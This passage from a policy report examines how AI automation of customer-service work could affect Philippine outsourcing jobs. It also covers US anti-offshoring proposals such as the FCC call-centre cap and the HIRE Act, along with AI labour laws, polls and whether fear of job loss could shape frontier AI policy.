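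Emigration could make anger over lost jobs less likely to turn into organised protest. The people most able to organise colleagues, with good English and some savings, are also among the most able to leave. Filipinos abroad can vote, but only about 1.7 million had registered for the 2022 election, and roughly four in ten of them voted. The money they send home also replaces some of their families' lost income. If rich countries admitted fewer workers, or used AI for the office jobs that emigrants might have taken, more of the people who lost work would still be in the Philippines at election time.

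## Restrictions on offshoring in countries that buy the work

American politicians have proposed three ways to keep more customer-service and office work in the United States. The first would limit how many calls phone and cable companies can handle abroad. The second would penalise companies that move call centres overseas, and the third would tax payments for foreign work. None seems to have taken effect by early December 2026. All three would make foreign workers more expensive or harder to use, which would give companies a stronger reason to buy AI agents.

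### The FCC's proposal

On 26 March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone, cable and satellite companies, voted to seek comments on new rules for foreign call centres. The vote was unanimous, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*. The rules in the FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) would cover landline and mobile phone companies, internet phone services that connect to ordinary numbers, cable companies and satellite television, as well as the internet access that these companies sell. They would not cover banks, insurers or retailers, which are the Philippine industry's largest clients.

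The proposal includes a cap on the share of customer-service calls that a company makes or answers abroad. The FCC asked whether 30% would be appropriate but left the number blank in the draft rule. It also asked whether to phase the cap in and whether to count incoming and outgoing calls together.

Companies would have to tell customers at the start of each call that the worker is outside the United States and that they can ask for someone based there. If a customer asked, the company would have to transfer the call without making the customer wait longer than if the call had gone straight to an American centre. Companies would therefore need spare staff in the United States even if few customers asked.

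Calls, emails and chats involving sensitive information, such as passwords, Social Security numbers or card details, would have to go to workers in the United States regardless of the cap. This rule could affect more work than the cap, because the draft also covers "account information", which a worker needs for almost any question about a bill.

Under the FCC's proposal, call-centre workers abroad would have to be proficient in spoken and written American Standard English. The FCC has not chosen a test, but it asked about using existing ones such as TOEFL, which many American universities use for foreign applicants. It also asked whether every worker should have to pass or a centre's average score would be enough. Companies would have to report their compliance, and internet providers would have to show on their price labels what percentage of calls they handle in the United States.

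The rules cover only one industry, but the Philippines could still lose about 105,000 jobs if American communications companies account for a tenth of its 1.68 million contact-centre and business-process jobs and a 30% cap makes them cut the share of calls they handle abroad from 80% to 30%. The tenth and the 80% are assumptions, since the FCC itself had to ask companies how many calls they handle abroad.

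The FCC also asked whether it could extend the rules to other industries through its control of phone numbers. If a business such as a bank uses American numbers at a foreign call centre, the phone company might have to get the business's written promise that the centre will follow the same rules. The National Retail Federation, which represents shops, told the FCC it feared the requirements would eventually spread to retailers, according to the trade publication CX Dive.

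Companies and trade groups filed their comments in early June. The FCC seems not to have adopted a final rule since then, and it would have to vote again to do so.

### The two bills in Congress

The Keep Call Centers in America Act (S. 2495) would apply to companies in every industry. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced it in July 2025. A company would have to notify the Labor Department 120 days before moving a call centre overseas. The department would publish a list of companies that had moved call-centre work abroad, and a company would stay on it for up to five years unless it brought the jobs back. Listed companies could not get new federal grants or federally guaranteed loans, and companies not on the list would have an advantage in bidding for federal contracts.

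The list would do little about work that moved abroad long ago, because the penalties apply only to moving jobs overseas. It would also matter little to a company that does not need federal money.

Other parts of the bill would affect existing foreign call centres. Workers would have to disclose their location at the start of each call, and companies would have to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. In both cases, the customer could ask for a person in the United States.

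The Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act, which Republican Senator Bernie Moreno introduced in September 2025, would make American companies pay a 25% tax on payments to foreign companies or individuals for work that benefits consumers in the United States. Companies could no longer deduct those payments from their taxable profits. The revenue would pay for training and apprenticeships for American workers. The tax would probably apply to many capability centres too, because a foreign subsidiary is a foreign company.

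Losing the deduction would cost a profitable company more than the tax itself. In the earlier example, an offshore contact costs $4, and the tax would raise that to $5. Because the company could not deduct the $5, it would have to earn $6.33 before the 21% corporate tax to cover it, 58% more than the contact costs now. The same contact costs $10 when handled domestically, so many companies would still save money by paying the tax and keeping the work abroad.

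Neither bill seems to have passed either chamber, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members of Congress have introduced similar call-centre bills since 2011, but none has passed.

### The case for bringing calls home

Brendan Carr, the FCC's Republican chairman, argues that foreign call centres have too often meant confusing service, delays and security risks. He also wants the jobs back, and wrote that "it is time for this offshoring to end" (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, supported seeking comments because people rely on customer support to fix problems with their phone and internet service (Gomez, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*).

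Carr cites the cable company Charter, which has promised to bring the call-centre jobs of Cox, a rival it was buying, back to the United States. This shows that a large company can afford to move such jobs back, but Charter also needed FCC approval for the $34.5 billion merger.

The evidence that foreign centres give worse service is weak. The FCC cites surveys in which customers were less satisfied with communications companies' call centres than with any other aspect of the companies. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, notes that the surveys covered call centres in general. The FCC also quotes customers who complained about language barriers, but these complaints come from a database of dissatisfied people and don't show whether callers to American centres are any happier.

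The privacy argument has a clearer example. In 2015 the FCC settled a case against AT&T after call-centre workers in three foreign countries looked up customers' details and sold them to people who wanted to unlock stolen phones. Workers abroad are also harder for American authorities to prosecute. The Chamber objects that one case from more than a decade ago does not show a widespread problem. The FCC also cites the $1.3 billion that Americans lost to call-centre fraud in 2023, but acknowledges that this figure mostly concerns criminal operations that never worked for a legitimate company.

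The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents many phone-company employees, says it has campaigned for more than a decade to bring call-centre jobs home. The union supports the Keep Call Centers in America Act, but Fierce Network reports that it thinks the FCC's proposals do too little to bring jobs back, partly because AI is another major reason the jobs are disappearing. The union also told the FCC that the agency had misidentified the causes of poor service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026).

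### Cost, waiting times and legal authority

The FCC's figures show why companies object. The agency puts the average customer-service salary at $2,904 a year in India and $5,115 in the Philippines, compared with $46,372 or $66,809 in the United States, depending on the source. Citing the widest gap, the Chamber warns that American salaries can be more than 20 times as high as those abroad. But comparing salaries overstates what clients save by going abroad, since a client pays $20,100 a year for a Philippine worker, roughly four times the worker's salary.

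The Chamber also expects longer waits, because foreign centres cover American nights and take extra calls when a storm cuts off service, and because transferred customers have to queue twice. CTIA, which represents AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, made a similar argument about transfers and said some of its members resolve more problems at their foreign centres than at home, according to PhoneArena's *AT&T, T-Mobile, and Verizon coalition explains why users wouldn't benefit*. The carriers have an interest in saying so, but they also hold data that could prove it, which the FCC has requested.

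Hiring enough Americans could be difficult. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2026), two groups of smaller communications companies, say the United States doesn't have enough call-centre capacity to take over large volumes of calls quickly. They also say annual attrition at American centres is 30–45%, so companies would have to keep recruiting. Small companies would have the most trouble because many rely on a single foreign partner and can't spread the work across several sites.

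Sellers of the work have also objected. GMA News reports that IBPAP filed comments with two American business groups, calling a percentage limit an arbitrary constraint on how companies use their resources.

The FCC may lack the power to adopt the rules. It relies heavily on section 201(b) of the Communications Act of 1934, which requires phone companies' charges and practices to be "just and reasonable". The Chamber argues that "practices" here means matters closely related to setting prices. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance add that the FCC would have to show that using a foreign call centre is itself unreasonable, which is harder than showing that some foreign centres give bad service.

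Recent Supreme Court decisions help the opponents. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what an unclear law means, rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading of it. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. The opponents say a national policy on where companies can employ people is such a decision.

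In reply, the FCC can cite a 2025 appeals-court ruling that section 201(b) allowed it to require phone companies to report leaks of customers' personal data. But Carr had voted against that rule because he thought the FCC lacked the authority. The FCC's case looks strongest for cable companies, because another law expressly lets it set standards for their customer service, and weakest for banks and retailers, which it does not normally regulate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC* names America First Legal, a conservative legal group, as the proposal's main defender and says the group offered no argument that existing law authorises the rules. A final rule would almost certainly face a lawsuit, which could delay it for years.

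### Would a cap bring jobs home or speed up automation?

When a company has to move a contact from an offshore worker to an American one, the cost of having a person handle it rises from $4 to $10 in the earlier example. An AI agent then has to resolve only 16% of contacts to pay for itself, down from 40%.

The FCC's draft leaves companies largely free to make that choice. The FCC said it was not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically, and it asked whether AI could help companies offset the cost of hiring Americans. The right to a transfer would apply only to calls handled abroad, so a customer talking to an AI agent running in an American data centre would have no right to be transferred to a person. The rule on sensitive information might restrict AI agents, however. If an AI agent does not count as a "customer representative" located in the United States, it could not reset a password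 by itself, although that is one of the easiest tasks to automate.

How the FCC counts calls could matter as much as the cap. The draft limits the percentage of calls that workers abroad can handle, but it is unclear whether calls resolved by AI count towards the total. The table shows a company with 1,000 calls, 80% of them handled abroad, and uses the costs from the earlier example. The AI agent tries every call first and resolves half.

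| | Resolved by AI | Handled abroad | Handled in the US | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no AI | 0 | 800 | 200 | $5,200 |
| No cap, with AI | 500 | 400 | 100 | $4,200 |
| 30% cap, no AI | 0 | 300 | 700 | $8,200 |
| 30% cap, with AI, if AI calls count towards the total | 500 | 300 | 200 | $4,800 |
| 30% cap, with AI, if they do not count | 500 | 150 | 350 | $5,700 |

If AI calls count, the company can obey the cap without hiring any Americans, and it spends less than it did before the cap. Even if they don't count, American workers handle half as many calls as they would under a cap without AI. The cap also raises the company's savings from adopting AI from $1,000 to between $2,500 and $3,400.

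The cap would still help some American workers. If the company was going to adopt AI anyway, American workers would handle 200 or 350 calls with the cap and only 100 without it. Workers in the Philippines would lose under every version. The result also depends on the AI agent resolving half of all calls, which may be too optimistic for companies with old billing systems. A company whose agent resolved only 10% of calls would need many more American workers.

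The HIRE Act would have a similar effect, because companies would not owe the tax on AI agents bought from American suppliers. If an offshore contact cost $6.33, an agent would have to resolve about 25% of contacts to pay for itself. The tax could therefore lead companies to automate work even where it was too low to make them move the work back to the United States.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act is the only one of the three proposals that clearly limits AI as a substitute. Some customers would use their right to speak to a person, which would lower the AI agent's resolution rate, and American-based workers would have to handle those contacts at $10 each. But a company that replaced an American call centre with AI would not go on the list of offshoring employers. The bill would only require the Labor Department to report on call-centre jobs lost to AI.

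AnswerConnect, which sells call answering by people, told the FCC that most businesses would respond to the proposal by adopting systems that rely mainly on AI. It argued that the rules give companies no reason to choose human workers, according to CX Dive. It also cited its own survey of 6,000 adults, in which 83% preferred talking to a person. AnswerConnect competes with AI agents, so it has an interest in this argument. Of the seven commenters CX Dive quoted at length, only AnswerConnect predicted more automation.

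Comments from other business groups suggest they would use more AI, though they did not threaten to replace workers. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance said their members were already investing in AI for customer service, and proposed voluntary disclosure of AI instead of mandatory rules. The Chamber, by contrast, argued that compliance spending would leave companies with less money for self-service tools. That could be true in the first year or two, but over a longer period a company would have good reason to spend money on an AI agent that cut its need for $10 contacts.

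A slow phase-in would make automation more likely. The FCC is considering one because companies need time to hire and open offices in the United States. The delay would also give them time to connect AI agents to their systems, and the agents would probably be better by the deadline.

### The anti-offshoring laws of the 2000s

American politicians tried to restrict offshoring once before, when companies began sending large numbers of office jobs to India. In 2004, legislators in about 40 states introduced roughly 200 bills, but only a few became law. Tennessee gave companies that used workers in the United States an advantage in bidding for some state contracts. New Jersey went further in 2005 and required contractors to do most state service work there. Congress passed a narrow limit on sending federal work abroad, but not Senator John Kerry's bill to make call-centre workers disclose their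 location.

These measures saved few jobs, sometimes at a high price. A contractor had moved New Jersey's helpline for welfare recipients to Mumbai, and after a public outcry the state paid several hundred thousand dollars extra to bring it back, which created about a dozen jobs. In 2003 Indiana cancelled a $15.2 million contract with an American subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services, although the company had bid about $8 million less than its nearest rival.

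The laws had little effect on the industry as a whole because they covered only government purchases, and private companies bought most of the work. Philippine outsourcing employment grew from about 100,000 in 2004 to more than 500,000 in 2010. Customers may have had more influence than legislators. In 2003, after complaints from business customers, Dell moved some of their support from Bengaluru back to the United States.

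The FCC's cap would be much stronger than the state laws because it would bind private companies. But a phone company that faces a cap in 2027 could buy an AI agent instead of hiring Americans. In 2004, a contractor that could not use foreign workers usually had to hire Americans because software could handle only the simplest calls.

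## Whether fear of job loss could change AI policy

Restrictions on offshoring leave companies free to replace workers with AI, so people who fear for their jobs may want governments to restrict AI itself. Legislators could limit how companies use it, make employers report the layoffs it causes, tax it to fund help for the people affected, or limit the development of stronger models. In the United States, fear of job losses has so far led to a few state laws on reporting and many bills that Congress has not passed. It has had little influence on policy towards the most capable models.

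### A right to reach a person

Spain's new customer-service law limits how companies can use AI agents. The law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), covers basic services and large companies above certain thresholds, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* (2025). Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to CAEB, a business federation in the Balearic Islands. They must let customers switch from a bot to a person at any point and answer 95% of calls in under three minutes. The time limit matters because a company could otherwise offer a person but leave callers waiting for an hour.

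The law is meant to help customers, but it also protects jobs. In the earlier example, an AI agent resolves 50 of every 100 contacts. If a fifth of those 50 customers asked for a person instead, people would handle 60 contacts, 20% more than before. A client with offshore staff would then save almost nothing by using the agent.

Some of the protected jobs could be abroad. Spain's right to speak to a person also applies when a company outsources its customer service, according to Confianza Online's *Guia sobre la Ley de Servicios a la Clientela*, so a Spanish company could presumably meet the requirement with workers in Colombia. By contrast, S. 2495 and the FCC's proposal would let some customers ask for a person in the United States.

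The European Union has a narrower rule. Since June 2026, people buying financial services online have been able to ask for a person instead of a chatbot, mainly before they sign a contract.

### Reporting layoffs that AI causes

Large American employers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. California's SB 951 will require these notices to disclose when AI caused the layoff, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. The law takes effect in July 2027, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it leaves the notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Employers can still replace staff with AI if they disclose it. Connecticut has had a similar rule since October.

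New York's experience suggests that employers will admit very little about AI's role in layoffs. The state began asking about AI in its layoff notices in 2025, and Giella reports that no employer cited it in the following year. Companies are more willing to mention AI elsewhere. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, American employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so one would expect several thousand of these cuts there each year.

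Both counts may be wrong, in opposite directions. Companies may overstate AI's role in job cuts to impress investors, and understate it to state labour departments to avoid questions.

In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). It would require certain companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their workforce, including layoffs and new hires, to the Labor Department, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). These reports would cover more than the state notices, which don't include reductions in hiring. The Senate sent the bill to a committee, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026.

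The bill was one of six in the year to March 2026 that dealt explicitly with AI's effects on work, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, by the research organisation GovAI. The six bills focused on collecting data and training workers. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI.

Most offshore job losses would not appear in these reports. An American bank that replaces an outsourced Philippine call centre with an AI agent lays off nobody in California, and the people who lose their jobs work for another company.

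### Taxes and unemployment benefits

Proposals to tax AI have made less progress than reporting laws. In September 2026, Democratic senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would make the companies benefiting most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). His *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists the presidents of two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, among the bill's endorsers.

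Such a tax would probably do little to slow automation in call centres. In the earlier example, each contact an AI agent attempts costs $1.60 ($1.00 for the attempt and $0.60 for errors), compared with $4 for an offshore worker, so the agent has to resolve 40% of contacts to pay for itself. If AI companies passed the tax on by raising the price of an attempt by 10%, the cost would rise to $1.70 and the required share to 42.5%. The revenue would go to Americans, so Filipino workers would benefit only from the small delay in automation.

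In October, the Democratic senator Ron Wyden proposed extending unemployment benefits from the current standard of up to 26 weeks to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). His bill would also cover more kinds of workers. The longer benefits suit a sudden shock better than a slow loss of entry-level jobs. Unemployment last reached 8.5% in 2020. All the job cuts that companies attributed to AI in 2026 come to less than 0.1% of the American labour force.

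### Limits on stronger models

Few proposals to restrict the most capable models mention jobs. One exception is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The programme would study harms including serious damage to labour markets, loss of control over AI systems, and use by foreign enemies. The bill does not seem to have passed either chamber.

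California passed SB 53 in September 2025, which requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in property damage, so even very large job losses would not count.

Limiting stronger models would also protect call-centre workers only indirectly. Existing models can handle many of their calls, as xAI's reported 70% resolution rate at Starlink suggests. A halt to development might leave the hardest calls to people, but clients could still spend years installing existing agents.

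All of these federal bills will lapse on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Kelly and Wyden if they reintroduce their bills. President Donald Trump could still veto anything that passes.

### What the polls asked

Americans of both parties want the government to protect workers from AI, but far fewer consider AI an important issue when they vote. The September AP-NORC figures in the table come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The YouGov figures come from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026), and the rest come from *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

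| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right"? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Same poll | How important should protecting workers be in the government's approach to AI? | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Same poll | The same question about competing with countries such as China | Slightly under half "extremely" or "very" important |
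| AP-NORC, October, 1,119 adults | Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | Economy 85%, AI 35% |
| Quinnipiac, September, 1,202 adults | Would you support independent AI safety standards even if they slowed development? | 86% yes |
| Economist/YouGov, September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans |

The 80% figure probably overstates the demand for new laws. People could call every goal important, and they were not told what protecting workers would involve or cost. Someone who wants training and someone who wants a ban on AI agents would give the same answer.

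But the 35% may understate how much jobs matter, because a person who lost work to AI could easily name the economy, rather than AI, as the issue. Politicians might then lose votes because of AI even if no one asks them for an AI policy.

Indians seem less worried about AI than Americans are. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. About half of Americans said yes, compared with about a fifth of Indians. The question was not about jobs, however, and Indians had heard much less about AI. The survey did not include the Philippines, and the Indian result is a poor guide to opinion there because outsourcing employs a larger share of Filipino workers.

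### Did AI change votes in the midterms?

The November 2026 elections provide some evidence that AI can affect votes, but that evidence concerns data centres rather than job loss. In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, and most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mathis's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) reports that several communities also voted to restrict them.

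Exit polls can't show how many people changed their vote because of data centres. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. The economy is a simpler explanation for the overall result, since people who called it bad voted for Democrats (CBS News, 2026).

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that members of Congress who favoured AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had rated every member's record on AI, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But the article does not give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, and if that share was similar, supporting AI made no difference.

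Newsweek's ratings help explain why data centres became an election issue and AI's effect on jobs did not. On a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages on jobs and the economy were close, so a voter worried about losing work to AI had little reason to switch parties. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

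Data centres also gave candidates an immediate issue to campaign on. A Democratic consultant told Newsweek that voters were paying higher electricity bills while the builders got tax breaks. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. Restrictions on building them could slow AI development, but people may support the restrictions because of their electricity bills rather than fear for their jobs.

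### Security, safety and China

The main disputes over frontier AI in 2026 were about security, safety and competition with China. Company leaders called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, amid concern that powerful models could escape human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage.

In September the White House and AI companies agreed on an accord that relies on company-run safeguards, outside audits and board oversight (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The accord created no regulator. The Pentagon also clashed with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and a federal appeals panel upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

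These priorities are almost the reverse of the public's. Nearly twice as many Americans gave high importance to protecting workers from AI as to competing with China. One reason may be that presidents already have powers to act on security. The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company, for example, but no agency can stop a bank from replacing its call centre with AI. Congress would have to pass a law, and its members do not yet agree on what they want.

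Security problems also tend to be easier to see than a slow fall in hiring, which economists may take years to measure, because a cyberattack has a date and a victim.

### How a shock in Manila could reach Washington or Brussels

Suppose an American bank replaces 5,000 workers at Philippine call centres with an AI agent from another American company. The workers can protest in Manila, and Philippine senators can hold a hearing, but the workers do not vote in the United States and their government has little leverage over either company.

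The companies that gain are much better placed to lobby. Consumers may gain too, though not enough to notice. If clients replaced 500,000 Philippine workers with AI, they would pay outsourcing firms about $10 billion less a year. North America's share of that would be almost $7 billion. This comes to roughly $50 per American household, even if AI cost nothing and companies passed on the whole saving. Few Americans would campaign to keep that saving, or give it up to protect workers abroad.

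American unions could use job losses in Manila as a warning. If employment in Philippine call centres fell by half while customer contacts kept growing, members of Congress would have much better evidence than a forecast. The warning might work if those losses came well before similar ones in the United States. But AI agents save more money when they replace expensive workers, so American call centres could shrink at the same time.

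Security concerns may influence policy more directly. The Philippines is a treaty ally that gives American forces access to bases near the South China Sea, so an economic crisis there would concern even American officials who care little about call centres. They would probably offer aid or better access to American markets. Slowing AI would conflict with their wish to stay ahead of China.

Extending Spain's rule across the EU might be the most useful European policy for workers in Manila, because it would preserve some work for people wherever they are. But Europe provides only 15–20% of Philippine outsourcing sales, and some European customers need service in languages that few Filipinos speak. Indian firms would have a similar problem, although software and back-office work depend less on the customer's language.

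### The case for a large effect

Fear of job loss would influence AI policy much more if office workers in rich countries lost their jobs at the same time. On the fast path, Philippine outsourcing employment falls by about 54% in the four years to the end of 2030. The same percentage loss among the about 2.8 million American customer-service representatives would eliminate 1.5 million jobs, or about 375,000 a year. That is nearly twice the yearly rate in the highest estimate of American job losses to Chinese imports.

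Other office workers might join them. Companies that cited AI for job cuts in November included insurers and consumer products makers as well as technology firms, according to Giella. People in these jobs live all over the country, so many members of Congress would hear from them.

Support for action could cross party lines. Hawley has already worked with Democrats on reporting job losses and on testing advanced models. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Unions might therefore find allies among people who fear the technology for other reasons, and together they could win limits on stronger models that neither group could get alone.

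### The case for a small effect

Job losses may also be too gradual and too spread out to produce such an alliance. Call centres can shrink by hiring fewer people, and their workers are spread more evenly across the United States than furniture or textile workers were. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think AI may change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment. In experiments, voters have objected less to automation than to offshoring.

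Politicians have easier ways to respond than restricting AI. They can order a report, pay for training or extend benefits without confronting AI companies or slowing economic growth. Those measures might satisfy enough voters to remove the pressure for stricter rules, even if they saved few jobs. Trump can also veto federal restrictions until his term ends in January 2029.

Fear of job loss therefore seems more likely to have a small effect on frontier policy over the next two years, with more reporting laws and perhaps more rights to reach a person. A recession could change that even if AI caused few of the job losses. Companies would cut staff quickly, some would attribute the cuts to AI, and voters might blame AI for the other cuts too, much as many Americans blamed trade for factory jobs lost to machines.
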